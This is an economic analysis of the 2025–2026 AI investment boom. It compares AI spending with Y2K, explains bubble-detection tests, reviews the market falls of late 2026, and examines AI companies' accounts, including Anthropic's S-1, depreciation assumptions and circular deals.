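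In *Was Y2K Behind the Business Investment Boom and Bust?*, Kliesen (2003) concludes that the size and timing of Y2K spending make it an unlikely cause of the boom and bust, but admits that solid data on the spending don't exist. None of these studies cleanly separates the effect of the end of Y2K purchases from that of the dot-com crash. That would require comparing companies that had old software in 1998 with similar companies whose systems could already handle the date, to see which cut their spending more. The available evidence suggests that Y2K played a small role.

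Suppliers had hoped that new projects would replace Y2K work. A consultant at the Chicago Fed's conference in December 1999 expected spending on internet business to rise from 20% of technology budgets that year to more than 50% in 2001 as Y2K work ended. People knew in advance when Y2K spending would stop, but the consultant did not foresee how soon the internet boom would end.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

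In *AI and the ghosts of tech booms past*, Colin Selfridge, a cyber security director at the technology services company CGI, uses Y2K to argue for careful preparation. He warns that if companies prevent the worst harms from AI, the warnings may later look hysterical. He wants companies to check what data their AI systems can access, what the systems can control and who is responsible when they fail. CGI sells cyber security services, so he has a commercial interest in this advice. For the investment boom, he turns to the dot-com crash instead, which is the better comparison because hardly anyone bought Y2K repairs expecting to profit from them.

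The preparedness paradox applies to warnings about AI's harms but not to promises about its gains. If a Y2K repair worked, nothing happened. Government Executive's *Y2K costs government, businesses $100 billion* (1999) quotes the commerce secretary, William Daley, as saying that "the potential cost of not doing anything was far greater" than $100 billion. Nobody could check this, because the losses he had in mind never appeared in any accounts. A company that buys AI to increase its output should eventually be able to show more output, lower costs or better products, and it can't treat the absence of any change as evidence that the investment succeeded.

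Engineers also understood the Y2K fault, although they badly misjudged how often it would matter. They could test a machine by setting its clock to 2000. Researchers can test today's AI models, but they cannot test the models of 2030 or observe how companies will use them. Forecasts of AI's effects are therefore harder to check in advance than forecasts about Y2K were.

The fixed date made Y2K spending unusually predictable. In October 1999, IDC could forecast that it would fall by more than four-fifths in 2000, because nobody would keep preparing for a date that had passed. AI spending has no such end date. It can continue for as long as investors expect large profits, and disappointing results may only lead them to expect the profits later. Investors who say that AI will pay off "eventually" can't be proved wrong by a particular date, whereas Yardeni was proved wrong when the recession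 he predicted for 2000 did not arrive.

AI investment is also several times larger relative to GDP than Y2K spending was. Y2K spending fell by about 0.25% of GDP in 2000, and the economy kept growing for most of the year. If a country invested 2% of GDP in AI and halved that in a year, spending would directly fall by 1% of GDP, though lower chip imports would offset part of the loss. The easy end of the Y2K programme is therefore weak evidence that an AI investment boom would end as easily.

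### The Citrini scenario of February 2026

A recent episode shows how expectations about AI can have effects before the expected events happen. In February 2026, Citrini Research, a small research firm, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, an essay in the form of a memo written in June 2028. The firm called it "a scenario, not a prediction". In the story, as Semafor's *Viral AI thought experiment drives tech sell-off* (2026) summarises it, companies replace office workers with AI, those workers spend less, and companies respond to falling revenues by replacing more workers. Mortgages and other loans go bad because lenders had counted on steady professional salaries.

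The essay spread over a weekend, and on Monday 23 February the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell by 1%. Shares in American Express and the delivery company DoorDash each fell by more than 6.5%, according to The Edge Singapore. Both companies were in industries the essay had described as vulnerable.

The essay was not the only cause. *Dow Drops 821 Points on AI, Tariff Concerns* (Horner, 2026) also mentions President Trump's plan to raise global tariffs to 15%. IBM fell 13%, its worst day since October 2000, after the AI company Anthropic said that its Claude Code tool could help to modernise programs in COBOL, an old language that runs mainly on IBM machines. Investors who sold IBM were reacting to a claim about an existing product rather than to the essay's story set in 2028. Many Y2K repairs had also involved COBOL. The railway company Union Pacific had estimated that converting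 its 7,000 COBOL programs would take 100 people a year.

In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, Krugman compares the reaction with the panic over Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which some listeners took for news. Traders in 2026 presumably knew that the essay they were reading was fiction, but they could still have had sensible reasons to sell. The essay may have persuaded some of them that a bad outcome was more likely than they had thought. Others may have sold because they expected it to frighten everyone else, as in Abreu and Brunnermeier's theory that prominent news prompts traders to sell together. In either case, the fall in prices provided no new evidence that AI would cause mass unemployment.

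The scenario's economics are also doubtful. If a company replaces an employee who earned $100,000 with software that costs $20,000, the remaining $80,000 goes to shareholders as profit or to customers as lower prices. Total spending falls only if the people who gain the money spend less of it than the employee did. That is possible, because shareholders are often rich and save a lot, but it would cause a national collapse only if it happened on a huge scale and governments and central banks responded weakly. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* that Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, accused Citrini of ignoring basic macroeconomics.

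In February, investors sold shares partly because they feared that AI would work too well, but at other times they have sold AI shares because they feared that it would not earn enough. A fall in share prices alone therefore doesn't show whether investors have become more or less impressed with the technology.

### What one false alarm can teach

The Y2K problem was real, though some people remember it as a hoax. Engineers found faults when they tested unrepaired systems, and one system that nobody had fixed in time gave patients wrong results. Brown and Campbell cite surveys in which most firms had already experienced some Y2K failures, generally minor ones, before the end of 1999. These failures did not add up to the disaster that some people expected.

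Public alarm about Y2K may also have helped prevent some of the predicted failures. Brown and Campbell imagine that each company discovers its own Y2K fault and nobody discusses the problem in public. A company would then pay for repairs only if they cost less than its own expected losses, and would largely ignore the harm to everyone else. Publicity made failures embarrassing, so large firms and those that others depended on spent more. It also gave companies a reason to exaggerate how prepared they were. Lawyers encouraged more cautious statements, and in one survey 22% of firms believed they were better prepared than their lawyers allowed them to say. Company statements made under such pressures are weak evidence, even when an observer knows roughly what the pressures are.

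The failure of the Y2K warnings also does not show that warnings about AI will probably fail. Y2K forecasters were wrong mainly about how often date errors would stop machines and spread to other systems, which has no bearing on whether AI will replace office workers or repay its investors. A researcher would need a long list of warnings about technology, including those that came true, to estimate how often such warnings fail, and a single famous failure is almost useless for this. British railway investors in the 1840s made the mistake of dismissing warnings because the sceptics of the 1830s had seemed to be wrong.

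Y2K supports some more modest conclusions. Companies spent about $100 billion because they believed computers might fail, but the amount they spent doesn't show how much damage the failures would have done. Nor is AI spending driven by managers' fear of falling behind their rivals evidence of how large AI's effects will be. If companies rush to buy chips before a shortage, their orders may later drop even though the chips are as useful as before, so sales over several years are a better guide to demand than sales in one year. Early growth figures also deserve caution, since the first estimate for the start of 2000 was almost four percentage points too high.

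Economists still can't say how much of the computer boom was due to Y2K, because companies did not consistently record which purchases they had made early and which they would have made anyway. Companies buying AI systems now could learn from this by recording what each system replaces and what they would have bought without it. This information would be much harder to reconstruct after a crash.

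## Market data: AI share prices and tests for a bubble

By several measures, American shares became about as expensive during the AI boom as they had been at the dot-com peak in 2000. Then, in October and November 2026, Nvidia lost almost half its value in less than seven weeks. Several causes of the fall had little to do with what AI can do, although many people took it as a judgment on the technology.

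### How expensive the shares are

The price-earnings ratio is a share's price divided by the company's yearly profit per share. A $100 share in a company that earns $5 a share has a ratio of 20. Analysts often use the profit they expect over the next year instead, so the ratio depends partly on how optimistic they are.

A price-earnings ratio based on a single year's profit can mislead. Suppose a chipmaker normally earns $2.50 a share but earns $5 during a shortage. At $100, its shares cost 20 times this year's earnings, which looks reasonable, but 40 times its normal earnings. Robert Shiller's version of the ratio therefore uses average profit over the past ten years, adjusted for inflation. But if the chipmaker's profits have doubled for good, the older years make its shares look more expensive than they are.

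| Measure for the S&P 500 | Dot-com peak | AI boom (late 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Price relative to forecast earnings | about 25 | about 23 |
| Price relative to ten-year average earnings | about 44 | above 40 |
| Five largest companies' share of the index | about 18% | about 30% |

The Economist's *How to spot a bubble* finds that the ten-year ratio has been higher only in 1999 and 2000, but that American shares cost over 60% more relative to sales than at the peak of the dot-com boom. Both can be true only if companies now keep much more of each dollar of sales as profit, so today's prices depend on unusually high profit margins lasting. For example, a company with $100 of sales and $5 of profit might have been worth $200 in 2000, or 40 times its earnings. If it now makes $8 of profit on the same sales, a price 60% higher, or $320, is still 40 times earnings. If competition pushes the profit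 back to $5, the same $320 price is 64 times earnings.

Concentration is the share of an index made up by its largest companies. The higher it is, the more a fall in those companies' share prices would hurt ordinary savers who hold the index, though it doesn't show that the companies are overpriced. If the five largest companies make up 30% of an index and lose half their value while other share prices stay the same, the index falls by 15%. At the 2000 level of concentration, it would have fallen by 9%.

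None of these measures helps much in predicting when share prices will fall. According to The Economist, high valuations predict low returns fairly well over ten years but are useless over one. Shares can stay expensive for years, or their valuations can fall because profits rise.

### Two tests for prices that grow too fast

Some economists test for a bubble by looking at how a price grows, so they don't have to calculate fundamental value. In the earlier example of a $150 share worth only $100, the extra $50 has to grow by about 21% a year for as long as it survives, to compensate investors for the risk that it vanishes. If the fundamental value grows by 5% a year, the share price rises by about 10% in the first year and nearly 13% in the fifth, because the faster-growing part accounts for more and more of the price. Statisticians call this kind of accelerating growth explosive.

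Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu designed the best-known test for it. A researcher takes a series of monthly prices, or better, prices divided by dividends or sales, and fits a simple equation to one stretch of it:

change this month = a + b × last month's level + recent changes + noise

For an ordinary share price, b is about zero, because this month's price is little help in predicting the next change. If b is clearly above zero, the series tends to rise faster the higher it already is. The researcher repeats the estimate for every stretch of months that is long enough and keeps the strongest result. An earlier version of the test always started from the first month, so the collapse of one bubble could hide the next. Finally, the researcher simulates thousands of series that have no explosive growth. If fewer than 5% of them produce a result at least as strong, the test counts the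 real series as explosive. The test can also estimate the month when the explosive growth began.

The test can't distinguish a bubble from a business that is growing explosively. Croucher (2026) reports in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* that Nvidia's quarterly revenue more than doubled in a year to $115.8 billion. If its share price had kept pace with those sales, the test could have indicated a bubble even without any speculation. Wang and Chen therefore recommend running the test on ratios such as price to sales. That helps, but even the ratio can rise sharply for a good reason, such as news that growth will last longer than investors had thought.

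The log-periodic model is more ambitious, because it also estimates when a run-up will end. It fits this curve to the price:

log price = A + B(T − t)^m + C(T − t)^m × cos(ω log(T − t) − φ)

Here t is today's date and T is the critical time, when the run-up can't continue and a crash is most likely. In the model, investors copy each other, so buying leads to more buying and the risk of a crash keeps growing.

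The B term makes the price rise faster and faster. With suitable values, a share rises from about $110 three years before T to $200 at T in six steps of about 10.5% each, which take 11, 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1 months. The cosine term adds dips that come closer together, for example at 16, 8, 4 and 2 months before T.

This curve has seven adjustable numbers, enough to fit many price charts that have nothing to do with bubbles. The estimate of T can also change a lot when the data start a few months earlier or later. A newer version adds a measure of hype in news and social media, but if researchers tune it on past bubbles, it may fit only those bubbles. The log-periodic model provides weaker evidence than the Phillips, Shi and Yu test, and neither shows that investors are wrong about AI.

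### Which parts of the AI industry look overpriced

Wang and Chen set out to judge AI shares with both tests, along with conventional valuation, measures of hype, and a check on whether spending on equipment can pay for itself. As of May 2026 they had described how a researcher could apply these methods but had not applied any of them to data. They base their conclusions about each part of the industry on existing evidence, so these are informed judgments rather than test results.

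| Part of the industry | What supports its prices | What could make them too high |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Large sales, high profit margins | Investors assume that a shortage will last |
| Cloud platforms | Established customers, strong finances | Companies build to keep up with rivals and earn little on it |
| Data centres and power | Scarce sites and electricity | Loans last longer than the equipment stays useful |
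| AI model developers | Fast adoption | High running costs, similar rival models, secretive deals |
| Applications | Tools for particular jobs | Customers can easily switch |
| Start-ups | A chance of a very large success | High valuations with little revenue |

They see the most bubble-like pricing among private model developers, application companies with thin profits, and speculative data-centre projects. They think the share prices of the largest listed chip and cloud companies are much better supported, because these companies already earn a lot of money. They conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts of it.

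This is plausible, but the parts depend on each other more than the table shows. If a bubble in start-ups bursts, cloud companies and chipmakers lose the sales that start-ups paid for with investors' money. Shortages can also exaggerate chipmakers' profits. A customer who needs 100 chips and expects to receive only half of any order may order 200, and will cancel the other 100 as soon as supply improves.

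### What happened to industries whose prices had doubled

Past booms are better evidence on crash risk, as long as researchers also count the booms that didn't end in a crash. In *Bubbles for Fama*, Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018) looked for every US industry since 1928 whose shares had at least doubled in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. They also required good returns over five years, to exclude industries that were only recovering from a slump. They found 40 cases up to 2012.

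They defined a crash as a fall of at least 40% that took place within the following two years. By this definition, 21 of the 40 industries crashed and 19 did not. The odds depended heavily on the size of the run-up:

| Return above the market's over two years | Chance of a crash in the next two years |
|---|---|
| 50% | 20% |
| 100% | 53% |
| 150% | 80% |

Yet someone who bought all 40 industries would have roughly broken even after two years, because the industries that didn't crash gained 46% on average and the rest lost 42%. Fama was therefore mostly right about average returns, even though the odds of a crash were higher.

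The computer software industry shows how hard it is to act on a steep rise in share prices. Its shares qualified as having risen steeply three times. They gained another 128% in the two years after August 1978, and after October 1992 they gained 42%. After March 1999 they rose by 59% in eleven months and then crashed. Among all the industries that crashed, prices rose by another 30% on average after qualifying and before they peaked.

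Share prices had become more volatile and had risen more abruptly in the industries that crashed than in the others. Their companies had also sold more new shares, the newest companies had gained the most, and the whole market had become more expensive relative to earnings. Heavy trading was common in both groups, so it did not distinguish them. In the American data, industries with rapidly growing sales were about as likely to crash as those without, which weakens the argument that AI companies' sales make a crash unlikely.

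Forty cases is a small sample, and the cases are not independent, because four belong to the dot-com boom and several others to the boom of the late 1920s. Greenwood and colleagues repeated the exercise with industries in other countries and found 107 run-ups, of which 53 crashed. This crash rate is close to the American one, which gives some support to that result, though many of these run-ups happened at the same time in different countries.

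For whole national markets, however, Goetzmann (2015), in *Bubble Investing*, used more than a century of data and found that a crash was only slightly more likely after a boom than at other times. Over 3,500 yearly observations included only four cases in which a market more than doubled in one year and lost more than half its value in the next. A national market contains many industries that rarely boom together, and it may double simply because a war or a slump has ended. The higher odds of a crash therefore apply more to AI shares as a group than to the S&P 500.

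Owen Lamont, an economist at the investment firm Acadian, has recently been worried by new share sales. Companies know their own prospects better than outsiders do, so when many of them sell shares, they may think those shares are overpriced. In January 2026, Lamont said AI was "not yet" a bubble. By November, in the week of Anthropic's record share sale, he put the odds at 70%, according to *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble* (Lichtenberg, 2026). His reasoning matches the historical evidence, but companies that need to pay for data centres have to raise money whether or not their shares are overpriced.

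### The 97% estimate from The Economist's archive

Marco Grotteria of London Business School and Afonso Monteiro and Constantine Yannelis of Cambridge University estimated a much higher probability, 97%, of an AI bubble in September 2026. Their estimate, reported in the news in November 2026, used a method based on 170 years of The Economist.

According to Wilkins's *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment* (2026), the economists used a language model to pick out about 468,000 articles that discussed financial markets in substance from a set of 796,000. The model scored each of these for signs of speculation, and the economists combined the scores into an index in three ways. Techkoll's *Studie uppskattar risken för AI-bubbla till 97 procent* (2026) adds that they checked the index against 22 bubbles in ten countries, including the railway boom of the 1840s, and reports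 a success rate of 74%.

Only one of the three methods gives 97%, while the other two give about 40%, which is still far above the historical average. Because methods built from the same articles disagree this much, the precise figure of 97% deserves little weight. The articles also stop in 2013. According to Sputnik's *研究：AI金融泡沫概率最高达97%* (2026), a Chinese-language summary by the Russian state news agency, the economists extended the index to 2026, so the estimate for the AI boom depends on that extension as well as on the articles.

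Journalists in the archive also overstated the risk of a crash. On average, their articles implied a 20% chance of a major market collapse within six months, while the actual frequency was 5.7%. According to a Financial Times article quoted in *Business journalists and bubbles* (Roush, 2026), the implied chance never fell below 12% during the period.

Grotteria accepts this and argues that unusually loud warnings are still informative. "The press cries wolf all the time," he said in a statement. "But sometimes, the wolf does come." Sputnik reports that a crash followed whenever the index rose above 40 to 50%. That would make even the two lower readings worrying, but such high readings must be rare, and a rule based on a few cases could easily fail next time. Hindsight may also distort the index, because a language model that learned about the 1929 crash in training may find more warning signs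 in a 1928 article than a reader would have found at the time. The economists may have guarded against this, but it is difficult to rule out.

*AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds* (The Intellectualist, 2026) points out that none of the study's three figures, including the 97%, measures the chance of an imminent crash or a recession. The title of London Business School's own article about the study, *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse* (Grotteria and Othen, 2026), blurs the difference between those figures and the chance of a crash.

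### The case from earnings

The investment banks Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan have defended AI share prices by pointing to earnings. If a company's profit rises from $2 to $10 a share and its price rises from $50 to $250, investors still pay 25 times earnings, so they have not become more optimistic about each dollar of profit. Many dot-com companies, by contrast, had no profits. Even the European Central Bank, which has warned about AI shares, accepts that the big cloud companies' earnings have broadly kept pace with expectations, as Croucher notes.

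This is a good answer to people who compare Nvidia with an internet start-up of 1999. It is a less convincing reason to expect high prices to last, because a constant ratio is reassuring only if the profits continue. The chipmaker in the earlier example also looked reasonably priced during its shortage. Chipmakers earn much of their money from other companies' spending on AI, so a drop in that spending could reduce both their profits and their share prices.

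The banks also have an interest in the argument, because they earn fees when AI companies sell shares or bonds, and those sales are easier when investors are confident. This doesn't make the earnings figures they cite wrong, and anyone can check the reported profits of listed companies. Their interest matters most for their forecasts, which are harder to check.

### The market falls of 2026

AI shares fell first in Asia. South Korea's main index, the KOSPI, lost about 44% in 40 days in late June and July 2026. The memory chip makers Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix had made up more than half of its value, and investors worried that American technology companies were earning too little from AI to keep buying so many chips. In China, an index of 50 technology companies listed in Shanghai had fallen 40% from July by the start of October. Export limits and weak demand contributed to the decline.

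American shares kept rising. Nvidia reached a record high on 6 October, and the next day *Investors warn of AI bubble as tech stocks reach record highs* (Rao, 2026) reported that gains for AI companies had outweighed declines in finance, health care and consumer businesses.

American shares then fell from 6 October to 20 November. Nvidia lost 47.5%, the Nasdaq index 17.9% and the S&P 500 11.6%, according to Bomey (2026), *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*. Nvidia's market value fell by more than $2.5 trillion, and its shares would have to rise by 90% to return to their peak.

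The worst week began with hopes that Anthropic's stock market debut would lift the whole sector. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 on Thursday 19 November, in the largest initial public offering in history, and they briefly reached $115.10. On Friday they closed at $88.91, Nvidia fell 14%, and the Nasdaq fell 5.3%. The Nasdaq lost 10% over the week, its worst weekly loss since March 2020, according to NPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026).

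Prices then recovered part of their losses. Nvidia's shares rose sharply on Monday 23 November, and Wall Street ended the month with its first two-day run of gains in weeks. But AI shares fell again on Friday 4 December, wiping out the market's gain for the week. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reports losses that day of 7.8% for Nvidia, 2.4% for the Nasdaq and 1.5% for the S&P 500, which closed at 7,297.

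The S&P 500 remained expensive by historical standards. If the index trades at 40 times its ten-year average earnings, an 11.6% fall lowers that multiple only to about 35, roughly double the ratio's average since the late nineteenth century.

### Four causes of the American fall

Higher interest rates can lower share prices without any news about AI. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, raised its main rate in September for the first time in over three years, and by late November the government was paying almost 5% a year to borrow for ten years. When safe bonds pay more, investors also require more from shares. A rise in the required return from 9% to 9.5% lowers the $100 share with 5% growth by 11%, to about $89, and the $200 share with 7% growth by 20%, to $160, under the constant-growth formula. The faster-growing company loses more, so higher rates would help explain why the Nasdaq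 fell further than the S&P 500. Higher rates also make it more expensive for AI companies to borrow for data centres.

Politics affected the sector more directly. In the elections on 3 November, voters in many places backed limits on new data centres, and the Democrats won both chambers of Congress after promising tougher rules for AI. If companies can't build as many data centres, they will buy fewer chips. Owners of existing data centres might benefit, because their capacity would become scarcer. A fall in share prices for this reason reflects public limits on how much AI companies can build rather than how well AI works.

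Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November amid a personal scandal that raised security concerns, and Bomey mentions a Reuters report that regulators were examining the company's accounting. Nvidia's shares jumped when the board reinstated Huang on 23 November, which suggests his departure accounted for part of the loss. But Nvidia's loss can't explain the whole market's fall. If Nvidia made up about 8% of the S&P 500 at its peak, its loss took roughly four percentage points off the index, about a third of the index's fall.

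The remaining cause is doubt about whether AI will earn enough to repay the investment in it. This is hard to separate from the other three causes in November because they all occurred within weeks of each other. Chip companies' results that week contained no bad surprises, so the Anthropic sale may have mattered mainly as a signal that other investors were losing confidence, as in Abreu and Brunnermeier's theory. Dan Ives, a technology analyst known for his optimism about AI, blamed a "perfect storm" of politics, interest rates and Huang's exit, and called the selling a panic.

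The fall on 4 December is easier to interpret. Bond yields fell that day because a weak jobs report made investors expect fewer interest rate increases from the Federal Reserve, which should have helped AI shares. Nvidia had more bad news of its own, including a report that it would miss a deadline for filing its accounts. But its competitors Broadcom and Advanced Micro Devices, which might have gained from Nvidia's troubles, were each down by about 8% in the afternoon, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). The most likely main cause is therefore doubt about AI's returns, which had grown after reports that OpenAI's revenue had barely risen in two months and was well below the company's target.

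### What a fall can show about AI's effect on output

When AI share prices fall because of interest rates, a scandal or an election, the fall gives almost no information about how much AI raises output. It gives some information if the cause is doubt about AI companies' profits, but that could be evidence of either a larger or a smaller effect on output.

Suppose an AI developer's shares halve because a rival offers an equally good model at a tenth of the price. The developer's investors lose money, but its customers can afford to use far more AI, so output will probably rise faster than before. Now suppose the shares halve because customers found that the software saved them no time and cancelled their subscriptions. Investors lose just as much, but this time AI is doing less for output than people had hoped. To tell the two cases apart, an observer would need to know whether customers across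 the industry are using more AI or less, and what they get from it. OpenAI's disappointing revenue is ambiguous for the same reason, since some of its customers may have moved to competitors.

The shares of companies that use AI may not be a better guide. On 4 December, more companies in the S&P 500 rose than fell, even though the index went down, which might suggest that investors had not decided AI was useless. But those shares were also responding to the jobs report and lower interest rates, and their prices may never have included much benefit from AI, in which case a loss of confidence in AI would have had little effect on them.

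A long fall in AI share prices could also lower output by itself, because companies would build fewer data centres, and a severe one could contribute to a recession.

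## Company accounts: AI spending, revenue and debt

Company accounts mostly record what companies have already spent and earned, so they are a useful check on the investor optimism that can raise share prices in a boom. But one AI company's spending is often another's revenue, so adding their figures together overstates the size of the AI industry.

### Spending beside revenue

The biggest spenders are the hyperscalers, the few companies that run cloud computing at the largest scale. In May 2026, *BofA says you’ll be 10x more productive with AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gave a projection of $658 billion for the year's capex at five of them: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. By September the projection had passed $800 billion (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026, *Financing the AI Buildout*). The same companies spent about $97 billion in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025.

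| Company | Latest figure | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers | Capex projected for 2026 | over $800 billion |
| Nvidia | Revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October | $463 billion |
| Anthropic | Revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter | $67 billion |
| OpenAI | Annualised revenue at the end of November | about $50 billion |

Nvidia sold about as much in three months as OpenAI and Anthropic together would sell in a year at these rates. This comparison overstates the gap between AI spending and revenue, because chips last for several years and the hyperscalers also earn money from AI by renting out computers and selling advertising. But most hyperscalers don't report AI revenue in a comparable way, so outsiders can't calculate the gap by subtracting total revenue from total spending.

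Nvidia's $115.8 billion figure rests, for now, on an earnings announcement. On 4 December the company missed the deadline for its full quarterly report because it had found material weaknesses in its financial controls, the internal checks meant to catch errors and fraud. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri*, reports that investors can no longer rely on the auditor's earlier approval of those controls. The weaknesses don't show that the figure is wrong, but they mean a mistake could have gone unnoticed.

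OpenAI's figure is instead annualised revenue, which is recent revenue, usually one month's, multiplied up to a year. If a company's monthly revenue climbs steadily from $1 billion in January to $4 billion in December, it earns $30 billion that year but can announce annualised revenue of $48 billion. According to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), OpenAI combines its subscription income with a projection of customer usage based on recent use. The result had grown by 50% between the second and third quarters, but at the end of November it was the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's target. Insiders said that customers had not increased their spending. OpenAI also made an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter, so investors still fund much of what it does.

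### What Anthropic's listing documents show

Anthropic had to publish much more detail before it sold shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) runs to more than 400 pages, and Tully (2026) picks out the main figures in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year before. Anthropic took in about 67 cents for each dollar it spent on computing in the last quarter of 2025, and about $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026.

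The accounts also show an $80 billion loss for the same six months, which has almost nothing to do with selling AI. Anthropic had borrowed from investors who could exchange their loans for shares. When the company's value rose, so did the value of what it owed them, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss. Excluding this increase and some other items, Anthropic made an operating profit of $1.62 billion, or 10% of revenue. This figure is more informative, but it slightly overstates profit because it leaves out the shares the company gives employees as pay.

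Alphabet and Amazon own stakes in Anthropic and reported gains when those stakes rose in value. The same increase in Anthropic's valuation can therefore appear as a large loss in Anthropic's accounts and as profit in its shareholders' accounts, even if Anthropic has gained no customers.

Anthropic's cash figures are harder to dismiss. In the first half of the year, it collected $3.93 billion more from its operations than it spent on them, and its capex was only $482 million. But capex is so low because Anthropic mostly rents its computers, so the cloud companies that buy the chips carry much of the investment. In return, Anthropic has signed contracts worth $630 billion, 70% of which it can't cancel. It must therefore pay $441 billion whether or not it needs the computers, which is more than six years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts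 its total computing commitments higher, at roughly $800 billion, and notes that revenue growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter. That is still fast, but Anthropic signed its contracts expecting years of rapid growth.

### How the assumed life of a chip changes profit

A company that pays $100 billion for chips doesn't report a $100 billion cost that year. It spreads the cost over the years it expects to use them, an accounting practice called depreciation. Over three years the cost is about $33 billion a year, and over six years it is about $17 billion. Suppose the chips also need $10 billion a year for electricity, buildings and staff, and investors want a 10% return:

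| Yearly amount | Three-year life | Six-year life |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation | $33 billion | $17 billion |
| Running costs | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| 10% return on $100 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Revenue needed | $53 billion | $37 billion |
| Profit reported if revenue is $45 billion | $2 billion | $18 billion |

With revenue of $45 billion, the company reports nine times as much profit when it assumes the longer useful life, although its chips, customers and cash are the same. Investors who pay 25 times earnings would value it at $450 billion instead of $50 billion.

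The table slightly overstates the revenue needed, because the owner gets part of the $100 billion back each year and no longer needs a return on that part. The exact yearly payment that recovers a cost with a return *r* over *n* years is:

payment = cost × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

This gives $40 billion a year over three years, or $23 billion a year over six. With running costs, the company needs annual revenue of $50 billion in the first case and $33 billion in the second.

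If the company assumes its chips will last six years but they are worthless after three, it reports profits of about $18 billion a year, or $55 billion in total, and then must write off the remaining $50 billion at once. Its profit over the whole period is only $5 billion, the same as under the three-year assumption. Assuming a longer life made the profits appear earlier, so shareholders who sold in the third year gained at the expense of those who bought from them.

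According to the newsletter ARPU, companies generally write off AI chips over five to six years. A chip can run for that long, but newer ones may do the same work so much more cheaply that nobody wants to rent it. But an old chip can still earn money on easier tasks, especially during a shortage. The right write-off period therefore depends on the pace of future inventions, which accountants cannot check.

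Depreciation also makes profits look high during a boom, even if companies correctly estimate how long their assets will last, because it spreads the cost over later years. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI data centre, and buildings and power the rest. If hyperscalers spend $800 billion in a year and write off the equipment over six years and the rest over 20, they deduct only about $100 billion from their profits in the first year. They deduct the other $700 billion later, even if they stop building. Strong hyperscaler earnings in 2026 are therefore weak evidence that that year's spending will pay off.

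### Do hyperscalers need another $2 trillion to $5 trillion?

Joachim Klement, a strategist at the investment bank Panmure Liberum, estimated in May 2026 that hyperscalers need an additional $2 trillion to $5 trillion of revenue to earn a 10% return. Lichtenberg reports this as an annual figure. Klement started with the $658 billion of capex and assumed that it would grow by 20% a year until 2030 and that the extra revenue would cost almost nothing to earn.

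A rough calculation gives a lower figure. Capex on that path totals $4.9 trillion over the five years. If it is split between equipment and buildings as before, hyperscalers would need about $940 billion a year to recover the money with a 10% return. If their running costs did not rise, $5 trillion a year, the top of Klement's range, would pay back all five years of spending in about twelve months. That is far more than a 10% return would require, unless the equipment becomes worthless very quickly.

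AI is expensive to run, and those costs could justify the estimate. If electricity, staff and other running costs take half of each dollar of revenue, the revenue needed doubles to about $1.9 trillion, close to the bottom of the range. If they take four-fifths, it rises to $4.7 trillion. The range is reasonable under these assumptions, but they contradict the estimate's own assumption about costs.

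The Chinese investment bank CICC (中金) also assumed a 10% return but arrived at about $1 trillion a year. It found that profit margins and equipment life matter more than revenue. If companies keep half their revenue after running costs, the equipment has to last about five years for the investment to earn anything. If they keep less than a fifth, even long-lived equipment doesn't cover the cost of capital.

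Reaching $1 trillion in yearly revenue by the end of 2030 would be hard but not absurd. OpenAI and Anthropic together have a yearly revenue rate of about $117 billion, which would have to grow by 71% a year for four years to reach that total without other companies. Both have recently grown faster than that, but OpenAI's revenue has not grown in the last two months.

Klement's estimate includes capital spending that has little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and it treats the spending plans as fixed. If revenue disappoints, companies can cancel projects they have not started, which would lower the amount they need to earn. Klement also estimates returns for single companies, such as −28.8% on Meta's planned spending, but Meta uses much of its AI to choose posts and advertisements, so any gain is part of its advertising revenue and hard to separate from the rest.

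### One dollar through a circular deal

In September 2025 Nvidia announced plans to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, which would use the money to help build data centres full of Nvidia chips. OpenAI also rents computers from Oracle, which buys chips from Nvidia. Suppose Nvidia invests one dollar, OpenAI spends it on Oracle's computers, and Oracle uses 60 cents of it to buy chips:

| Payment | In the payer's accounts | In the recipient's accounts |
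|---|---|---|
| Nvidia buys $1 of OpenAI shares | An investment worth $1 | $1 of new capital |
| OpenAI pays Oracle $1 | A cost of $1 | Revenue of $1 |
| Oracle pays Nvidia 60 cents | Chips worth 60 cents | Revenue of 60 cents |

Oracle and Nvidia now report $1.60 of revenue between them, and Nvidia still has an investment in OpenAI worth $1. Only OpenAI reports a cost. These entries are all correct, even though no one outside the three companies has bought anything. If OpenAI's growing use of computers persuades other investors to pay more for its shares, Nvidia can also correctly report a gain on its stake.

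Oracle usually has to buy the chips, often with borrowed money, before OpenAI can rent them. OpenAI's promise to rent them can therefore lead to revenue for Nvidia long before OpenAI pays.

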